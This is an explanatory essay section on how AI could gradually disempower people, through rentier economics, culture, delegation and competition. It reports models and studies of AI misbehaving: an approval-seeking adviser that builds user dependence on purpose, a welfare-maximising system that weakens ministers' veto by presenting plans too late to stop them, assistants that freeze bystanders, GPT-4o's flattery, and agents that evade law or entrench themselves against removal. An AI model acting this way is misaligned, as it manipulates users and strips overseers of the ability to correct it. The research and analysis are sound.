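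Beblawi's definition fits AI only in part. AI could leave a small number of people generating most of a country's wealth, but the profits would go first to private companies, and the state would have to tax them over the resistance of some of the world's richest firms. Only countries that export AI would receive rents from foreigners. Most countries would be buying it, so they could lose taxes on wages without gaining an AI industry to tax. Their governments might neglect people because they were short of money, which is a different problem from Kuwait's.

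The size of the rents is also uncertain. An oil producer earns them because nobody else can pump its oil. If many firms sell similar AI models, competition could push the price down towards the cost of running them, and their users would get much of the benefit. Rents would then go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, perhaps chips, energy or land.

Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where about three quarters of people live in extreme poverty. But untapped minerals produce no income, and the country has suffered decades of war. A commenter on a forum post about *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes.

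The argument also depends on governments acting somewhat like investors, who spend money only where it brings a return. But democratic governments spend heavily on people who they don't expect to pay taxes in future, including the very old and the severely disabled, because voters want them to. Losing the economic reason to care for people would matter less if the electoral reason remained strong. The worst outcome therefore also requires people in power to find a way to ignore elections, and the studies of oil give only modest support for that in established democracies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a similar future, in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he presents it as a tail risk, meaning an extreme and unlikely outcome, whereas Drago and Laine regard the future they describe as the default.

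### Ideas that depend on their carriers

Voters can keep control of a government only if they still want what is good for them and know what that is. Both depend on culture, meaning the beliefs, skills, habits and tastes that people learn from one another. Researchers who study cultural evolution, a field that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson helped found with *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), treat culture as a process of copying and selection. People differ in what they believe and do, and they copy some people more than others, often the successful or the popular. The beliefs and habits of those people then spread.

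The process can produce useful customs that nobody understands. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and some Amazonian peoples spend days scraping, washing, boiling and resting it before eating it. A cook who skipped half the steps would notice nothing wrong at first, because the poison can take years to cause harm. Joseph Henrich discusses this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Families kept the whole procedure by copying their elders, and families that skipped steps presumably fared worse.

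The same reasoning suggests that ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and relied on converts and adopted children to replace those who died. When the converts stopped coming, the sect dwindled to a handful of people. But an idea can harm its carriers and still flourish if it spreads fast enough or harms them late enough. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women but lasted for centuries, partly because it improved their marriage prospects, and cigarettes spread around the world although they kill about half of those who keep smoking.

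A doctrine that spreads only through its followers is limited in how much it can harm them. Suppose each follower recruits one new person every 20 years. A follower who stays active for 40 years recruits two people, and the doctrine spreads. If the doctrine ruins its followers after four years, each recruits only 0.2 people on average, and it dies out unless they recruit more than five times as fast.

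AI can also sustain a doctrine that harms its followers. If AI systems recruit 1,000 people a year and each remains a follower for four years, the doctrine will keep about 4,000 followers indefinitely, even if they fare badly and recruit nobody themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human involvement has so far kept culture roughly compatible with human needs, because people had to create it, choose it and pass it on. Recommendation algorithms already do some of the choosing by selecting which videos people see. When AI also writes the scripts and chatbots repeat the contents in private conversations, an idea might spread mostly from machine to machine and reach people only at the end. Harm to people might then do little to stop the spread, since a chatbot can keep repeating bad dietary advice without becoming ill.

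People can reject some of the culture that reaches them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will do well, and that others, including later generations, will copy the second group. The author doesn't claim this is decisive. Such copying should work best against harms that appear soon and affect some people more than others, such as a fad diet or an addictive game. It would work less well if nearly everyone adopted the same habit, because there would be few people left to compare with. It would also work less well against a slow loss of political influence, which does not make one neighbour look worse off than another.

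Customers provide a second check. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and a chatbot that gave obviously ruinous advice would lose users to its competitors. However, ratings only record whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, and people can like things that are bad for them, including flattery. Like the older process, this check works only as far as people can tell what is good for them.

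### What AI has measurably changed

AI already writes much of what people publish. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated its share from changes in word frequencies. By late 2024, AI had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in financial consumer complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on a sample of 65,000 English-language articles and classified about half of those published from late 2024 onwards as mostly AI-written.

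AI's share of published text can differ from its share of readers' attention. Graphite also found that people wrote about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Detectors make mistakes, and an article drafted by a person and polished by a chatbot is hard to classify as either human or AI writing. These figures also predate the latest models, so the current share could be quite different.

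There is some evidence that people pick up words from AI. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. In the 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", up to 51% more often than in the preceding three years. Using these words more often is harmless. Some speakers may also have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, in which case the study partly measured changes in writing rather than speech.

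In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant whose suggestions the researchers had secretly tilted towards one side. Those with an assistant leaned towards its side both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The experiment is a good model of how influence might spread without anyone trying to persuade, since the participants had only asked for help with their sentences. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the task, so it is unknown how long the change lasted.

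Much larger experiments have tested deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. These methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This trade-off is worrying if competition for attention shapes what AI tells people.

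In a newer preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because giving costs people money. But a single donation doesn't show a lasting change of loyalty, and in an election several campaigns would be using such systems against one another.

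Influence can leave people better informed, as a teacher's does, so none of this shows that culture has stopped serving people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot was about as influential as a worried observer might fear, but its influence was probably good for most participants.

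To show that culture no longer serves human interests, a study would have to find a habit or belief that leaves people worse off but spreads anyway because AI keeps passing it on. Research on companion chatbots comes closest. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked longer. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varied the amount of use, and it would have to run much longer than four weeks to show whether people notice the harm and give up the habit.

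## How delegating decisions removes control step by step

People can lose influence because institutions stop needing them, but they can also hand it over one decision at a time. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleague Boudreaux (2026) try to measure the combined effect of many small handovers. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

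### Counting who can decide

The model is built on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Any four members are decisive but not minimal, since three would be enough, so the committee's minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

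Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

- **Distribution of decisive coalitions:** which groups can settle which choices. The committee's power is evenly spread, since each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions.
- **Minimal coalition size:** how many members it takes to decide, which here is three.
- **Composition of minimal coalitions:** how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems. At the start, all of them are people.

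They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is disenfranchisement, where people no longer take part in a decision. Suppose a city cuts the five-member committee to three because software now does the routine work. Any two members can then decide, so the number of minimal coalitions (the smallest groups that can carry a vote) falls from ten to three, and the two people removed lose their say.

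Another is AI enfranchisement, where AI systems join the deciding group. If two AI systems get a vote each alongside the original five people, a majority takes four votes, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are entirely human. If both systems run on the same model and always vote alike, they need the support of just two people, while their opponents need four of the five. With four such systems, one human ally is enough. With six, the systems have a majority, and people's votes can no longer change the result. Members who always follow a system's recommendation in effect give it their votes too.

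The remaining route is agenda control, where an AI system chooses which options people see.

### A committee in which everyone keeps a vote

Suppose the five members have to decide what to build on an empty plot. Residents send in hundreds of ideas, and an AI system picks two for the committee to vote on. The members would rank four of the ideas like this:

| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
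|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Housing | Car park |
| Ben | Park | Housing | Library | Car park |
| Chloe | Library | Park | Housing | Car park |
| Dev | Housing | Park | Car park | Library |
| Eva | Car park | Park | Library | Housing |

The park would beat any of the other three options by four votes to one. But if the system shortlists the library and housing, the library wins by three to two. If it shortlists housing and the car park, housing wins by four to one. The system can therefore make the park, the library or housing win without casting a vote. It can't make the car park win, because the car park loses to every other option.

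The system can block the park alone by leaving it off the list, because then even all five members together cannot choose it. This loss of control appears only in a count that includes the rejected ideas. Counting only the votes still gives ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three humans. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes because people never learn which options the AI excluded.

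Human officials have long had the power to set agendas. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues studied an agenda setter who can keep proposing changes for others to vote on. AI could extend this power much further, because a clerk shapes the agenda of one committee, while thousands of committees might use the same model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models could in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. It adds that the public can vote out a reckless president, but may have no such check on an AI system and may not know why it acted as it did.

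### The terminal state

Moon and Boudreaux call the mathematical end point of this process a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee with six identical AI systems has reached this state for its own decisions, and so has a country under an absolute monarch. A group that decides everything unanimously also fits the description, since its only decisive coalition is the whole group. Telling these cases apart requires the other measures. A terminal state is dangerous when the coalition is small and includes few or no people.

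The city could abolish its committee and start again, so nothing in the count makes the terminal state permanent. Only obstacles like the ones Boudreaux lists, such as lost skills, would make it permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses one number for how much influence people have at a given time and another for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A committee that always accepts the AI's shortlist has little influence, but the risk of permanent loss is low if the city council can switch the system off next week.

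The model suits boards and parliaments better than whole societies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from markets, culture and the competition of ideas. Nobody can list the decisive coalitions for what people will eat or believe in 2040. Even within a government, someone has to judge which decisions matter, because a simple count gives choosing a school menu the same weight as declaring war.

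### An adviser that people stop checking

An AI system doesn't need a vote or control of the agenda to shape decisions if people follow its advice. Some researchers have proposed "boxing" advanced AI, which means letting it answer questions but not act, because people can always ignore the answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what happens as people gradually stop overruling the advice. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone. The driver still has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

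Oberman measures reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1. After each round of advice, it changes as follows:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and δ is 0, reliance grows from zero to about 14% after 15 rounds and 50% after 69. If δ is half of η, reliance levels off at two thirds.

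Oberman then asks when an adviser would build reliance on purpose. He assumes that the system's reward is user approval, and that people who already rely on it rate it more highly. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user rely on it more. In his numerical example, an answer that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately and can raise it by 0.01 in each later round. The system values each round 5% less than the one before. The later gains are worth at most about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is too little to make up for the initial loss, but about 0.102 in a session of 16, which is enough. If the relationship has no fixed end, his formulas imply that the system does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice nearly half the time, and then giving the most helpful answers.

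The same system with the same reward can therefore be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in long ones, and developers who tested it only in short sessions would miss the problem. A single check at launch doesn't help either, because the conversation changes how much influence each later message has. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on reliance would limit how much control the user can still lose, and that frequent resets would remove the incentive to build dependence. Resets do less for users who start each session already trusting the system. Neither safeguard undoes what people have already done on the system's advice, and both make a good adviser less useful.

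This result is theoretical and not based on data. The model leaves out drivers who learn from advice, for example by guessing that there is traffic ahead and choosing a third route. This omission probably makes the model too pessimistic. It also leaves out the loss of skills and changes in what people want, which could make it too optimistic.

### Why a benevolent system might weaken the human veto

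Oberman's adviser seeks approval, but Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI system whose only goal is human welfare could have a reason to weaken human control. Imagine a system that runs a country's hospitals and tries to make everyone as healthy as possible, while ministers keep the power to overrule it. If the system is certain of both its goal and its competence, it will treat any intervention by the ministers as a risk to people's health. It has no reason to kill anyone, because that would defeat its goal. But it could send the ministers its plans after hospitals have signed the contracts, or make itself so useful that the ministers never object. They would still have a veto but never use it effectively, much like the politicians under Asimov's Machines.

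Clark argues that even a system that cares about welfare would give very little weight to the harm this does to the ministers, because so few people hold the veto. If ending the threat of intervention would bring the system 1% closer to its goal, then under his assumptions the harm would outweigh that gain only when at least 1% of the population held the veto. For a system that serves the whole world, that would be about 80 million people.

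One of these assumptions, that only the overseers lose anything, is doubtful because a whole population may care whether anyone can still overrule the system that runs its hospitals. Clark also accepts that his argument covers only systems that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to preserve the veto, because an intervention is evidence that it has made a mistake. Researchers disagree about how many real systems treat their goals as settled. Clark also shows only that an incentive exists, not that it is strong enough to affect what a system does.

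### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions conflict with those values. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy before nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. By this definition,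 losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe distortion of reality, for example, means that the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

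The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, following instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Distorted beliefs came mostly from the assistant agreeing with what users already suspected, and less often from things it invented.

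The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that people had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that AI had led people to act against their own values in 0.018%. Most of those with distorted beliefs kept believing them. Some users regretted messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

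In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The moderate and severe cases also received more positive ratings than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, though people might also rate an assistant highly because they wanted to defer to it.

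The data come from one company's product, and nearly all the ratings come from the company's own AI. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The results support the limited conclusion that most people who use a chatbot keep control of their decisions, while a small share hand over very personal ones. The study doesn't measure whether voters or employees are losing influence over institutions.

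### When one person's assistant disempowers another

People can also lose influence when someone else delegates decisions. If a manager's AI assistant keeps booking the few available meeting rooms, the rest of the team will struggle to organise its own work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulations on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a bystander each try to reach changing goals, while an AI assistant trained to help only the user moves boxes that may block their way.

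The researchers measured each person's "empowerment", meaning how strongly their moves affect the grid three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

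| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant produced both the lowest and the highest rate. The researchers suggest that when it pursued an inferred goal, it treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. When it maximised the user's empowerment, its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene. The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two least capable assistants.

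The rates measure how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. An assistant that was equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%, so several of the middling rates are weak evidence that assistants generally disempower others. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, although it comes from an assistant that could freeze people. Unlike real colleagues, the simulated people never adapt or complain.

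Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Any such objective has to specify how much each person's influence counts. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes giving more weight to people with less power, so the total rises when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Adding an all-powerful person to the population would leave the total unchanged.

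### Telling useful delegation from lost control

Delegation often gives people more control over what they care about. A patient who lets a good surgeon operate has more control over their health than one who tries to treat themselves, even though the surgeon makes every decision in the operating theatre. Boudreaux says his agency has grown with AI because he can now write apps and build simulations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every part of a system.

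A patient who relies on a surgeon still chooses the goal, can refuse the operation or find another surgeon, and can usually tell afterwards whether it worked. Professional ethics and the law also limit what the surgeon may do. A person who delegates to AI has similar control if they can change the goal, judge the result and replace the system, but less if the system is also their only source of information about how well it is doing.

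Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles, but he gives no figures for these. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If bank managers reject only 2% of an AI system's loan recommendations, the system may be excellent or the managers may have stopped reading them. The bank could find out by planting 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If the managers catch 90, the low rate probably reflects good recommendations, but if they catch only 10, their approval is little evidence that a recommendation is sound. A high override rate is not always reassuring either, because managers might reject good advice out of habit or prejudice.

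People can check decisions only if they have enough time to review them. An official who has to approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which may be enough for a parking permit but not for an asylum claim. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, argues that institutions which treat human deliberation as a bottleneck will keep cutting it. Competitors who decide faster would add to that pressure. If review time falls while cases become more complex, people are probably losing control, even if a person still signs every decision.

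An AI system that handles one task is easier to judge and replace than one that handles many. How a system comes to handle more tasks also matters. If a hospital tests a system on X-rays, likes the results and votes to use it for other scans, it can revisit that decision. But if staff start using the system for other scans because it is already on their screens, the hospital may never have decided to expand its use. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) stresses that handing decisions to AI results from human choices and is not inevitable. Those choices are easier to reverse, however, if someone knows they were made.

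None of these three indicators would reveal the missing park, because the committee can debate the library for weeks and freely reject it. To test for agenda control separately, the city could show members a random sample of the ideas the system excluded and record how often they would have preferred one to the winner.

A similar comparison works for advice. Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If an organisation asked its staff to do the same, it could see how often the advice changed their minds and check later whether the changes were improvements. Frequent changes that turned out well would suggest the staff were using a good expert. If they kept switching to the AI's answer even when their own had been better, they would be deferring to it at the expense of their own goals.

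## How competition turns small advantages into concentrated power

Checking delegated decisions takes time, so an organisation that skips the checks can act sooner. Suppose two insurers buy the same claims software. The first has staff review every decision, while the second lets the software pay or refuse claims by itself. If the software is good enough, the second insurer has lower costs, charges less and gains customers. Ten years later, software settles most claims in the market, although many customers would rather deal with a person. If the software wrongly refuses too many claims, the first insurer gains customers instead.

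This is selection, in which whatever grows faster makes up a growing share of the total, whether or not anyone wants it to. It could spread delegation through a whole economy, and could also turn one group's small lead into control of most resources.

### Pressure on firms and states

The careful insurer will probably copy its rival before going bankrupt, because its managers can see what is coming. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, compares this in an interview with 80,000 Hours to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash. This is called "vicarious selection", and it makes competition hard to observe, because firms and governments may adopt a technology for fear of losing, without any of them losing.

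Dafoe thinks competition explains why people who make free choices day to day seem to have so little control over technology in the long run. A community can live as it likes for a while, but it needs resources, so it has to compete economically, and it may eventually have to defend itself. His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up firearms, since villagers kept many to protect their crops. Japan could limit guns as long as the sea kept stronger powers away, but it fell far behind Western navies, and in 1853 an American squadron with steamships and heavy cannon arrived to demand trade. About 15 years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

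In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because a country that falls behind is vulnerable to attack or coercion. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot. The threat of invasion does not shape British housing policy, for example, so this pressure should be stronger in weapons and cyber operations than in most of what a government does.

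Keeping people in charge can be hard in those areas. Dafoe (2022) recounts that the US Defense Department long prioritized human approval for the use of autonomous weapons, but even the policy's supporters conceded that it cannot work when a response has to be instant. He also uses a simple game to estimate how much danger two rivals might accept. Each side raises the stakes until one withdraws, and under standard assumptions each sacrifices, on average, a third of what the prize is worth to it. If leaders valued winning the AI race as much as avoiding a nuclear war, they might rationally accept up to a 33% chance of such a war. Real leaders could accept more, because they may misjudge the risk or feel that their honour is at stake.

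Dafoe argued in *AI Governance* (2020) that competition can erode anything that reduces performance, including safety, privacy and equality. He called this "value erosion". One objection is that two centuries of fierce competition have left most people richer and freer. Dafoe replies, much as Drago and Laine do, that this lasted only because economies needed educated, free workers. But competition can also improve safety when buyers can judge it and care about it. Carmakers, for example, advertise their crash-test results. The danger is greatest where the harm is hard to see or falls on someone other than the buyer.

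### Whether AI systems evolve

Firms and states are not the only things that compete. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems themselves. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation:** individuals differ.
- **Retention, or inheritance:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
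- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Chrome gained users by adding features they liked, while Internet Explorer lost users as it became slow and insecure. Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

He expects the AI systems that spread most to be "selfish", meaning they behave in ways that help them spread, often at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies may copy it. Or suppose a firm can easily switch off one of its AI systems, but daily operations depend so heavily on another that removing it would stop work for a week.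 The tightly integrated system is more likely to survive the next round of cuts.

This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates someone's job is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard a spreadsheet that replaces a clerk is selfish too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also counts AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems. The breadth makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes that finding less alarming, because a system that spreads by being useful will not necessarily deceive its owner.

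Today's AI systems meet all three conditions to some degree. They differ in their training, instructions and tools, though thousands of products may run on the same few models, which limits the variation. Developers reuse code, data and sometimes the output of older models, so new models resemble old ones. Popular models attract more investment and imitators. This is enough for selection to occur, but the three conditions don't determine which traits it favours. Wolves and dogs both evolved by selection, but dogs became friendly because people chose which ones to breed.

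For now, AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on the leading systems is training, which adjusts a model step by step towards an objective its developers chose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a process in which people decide which systems get computing power and therefore multiply, but the systems determine what their descendants are like. People could then choose among the available designs but have little influence over which designs appear.

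AI developers can also select for the wrong traits. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' ratings in training. That August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but many users were attached to the old one and protested, so the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment had made the model hard to remove without any planning by the model, much as Hendrycks predicted, but the delay lasted about six months and people stayed in charge throughout.

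If people stopped choosing which systems multiply, the change might be hard to notice at first. Hendrycks points out that the speed of evolution depends on generations, not years, and that AI generations could become extremely short. AI systems can also pass on what they learn, whereas animals pass on mostly genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) studies how this changes the speed of adaptation. But *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection can still take many human generations if the type it favours starts out rare or has only a small advantage. In its model, AI systems that were well aligned under human control stay aligned for a time after that control ends, even if the new conditions no longer favour alignment. Good behaviour soon after people gave up control would therefore be poor evidence that it would last.

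### From a growth advantage to a dominant share

A simple equation from evolutionary theory, the replicator equation, shows how a growth advantage can add up. Let s be a group's share of all resources and d its growth advantage, meaning how much faster its resources grow than everyone else's. Then the share changes at the rate

ds/dt = d × s × (1 − s)

The group's share rises slowly at first because a small group adds little even when it grows fast. The share rises fastest when it reaches one half, then slows because less is left to gain. The group could be a firm, a country, or all the firms that let AI make their decisions.

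Suppose a group starts with 5% of all resources, and its resources grow by 10% a year while everyone else's grow by 3%. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 5 to 95 and rises by about 6.8% a year, since 1.10 divided by 1.03 is about 1.068. The group holds half of all resources once this ratio has grown 19-fold, which takes about 45 years. If its resources grow by 30% a year instead, it takes about 13 years.

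| Years | Share at 10% growth | Share at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 35% |
| 20 | 16% | 85% |
| 30 | 27% | 98% |
| 45 | 50% | more than 99% |

In the slower case, the group gains only four percentage points in the first decade, which would attract little attention. The others lose only in relative terms. After 45 years of 3% growth, they have almost four times as much as they started with.

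The projection assumes a constant advantage, but few advantages stay constant, because growth usually gets harder once a group has used its best opportunities. If the advantage in the slower case halves every ten years, the group's share never gets above about 12%. Under the same assumption, the faster group's share still passes half, but after about 30 years instead of 13, and it levels off near 60%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Dafoe notes that a country gains little from its 300th nuclear warhead, whereas each improvement in AI might keep bringing a significant strategic advantage.

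Imitation can be even more effective. If the others copy the group's methods and raise their growth from 3% to 8% a year, a group growing at 10% needs about 160 years to reach half of the total. Antitrust law can help competitors copy a leader. In 1956, for example, the US government made AT&T license its existing patents to other American companies free of charge. Authorities can also break up a leading firm or stop it from buying its challengers.

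Rivals can also combine against a leader. Until the leader holds half of all resources, the others together have more, and they can pool their research or refuse to trade with it. But a leader can use similar methods to stay ahead. For example, the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which makes it harder for China to catch up.

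A government could also redistribute some of the gains. To keep a group's share of all resources at half, it would have to transfer about 3% of the group's resources to everyone else each year if those resources grew by 10% a year, or about 10% if they grew by 30%. Few governments tax wealth that heavily, and a group that owned half of everything would have plenty of money to lobby against such a tax.

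The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could also widen the advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. If that continued, whoever controlled a large share of those systems could grow much faster than the groups in the example. But their wealth might not grow as fast as their cognitive labour, because building factories, running experiments and waiting for customers to decide all take time.

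### How concentrated the AI industry is

Computing power is the most concentrated part of the AI industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia sells most of the chips that train AI models, and two direct customers provided 39% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

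Revenue from AI models is concentrated too, but the leader has changed. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that three companies received 88% of what businesses spent on access to large language models. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In 2023, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution.

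Antitrust authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Under US guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. On these estimates, the three companies alone account for about 2,700 points in 2023 and 2,800 in 2025. The leader lost nearly half its share, yet the market was no less concentrated, because most of the customers it lost went to the other two. A change of leader shows that no single company has a secure hold on the market, but power may still be concentrated in a few companies.

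The models themselves were becoming more alike. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap in user ratings between the best model and the tenth-best had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models on average. This is strong evidence of imitation, which extended 45 years to 160 in the example.

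A three-month lag can matter more when progress speeds up. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, a model three months behind can do tasks only about half as long. Anyone who downloads a model also needs a data centre to run it on a large scale. A government that can run ten million copies of a model has far more power than a small firm that can run ten, even if the copies are identical. Open models therefore spread knowledge of how to build AI more widely than the ability to use it on a large scale.

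### Drift towards machines and control by a few people
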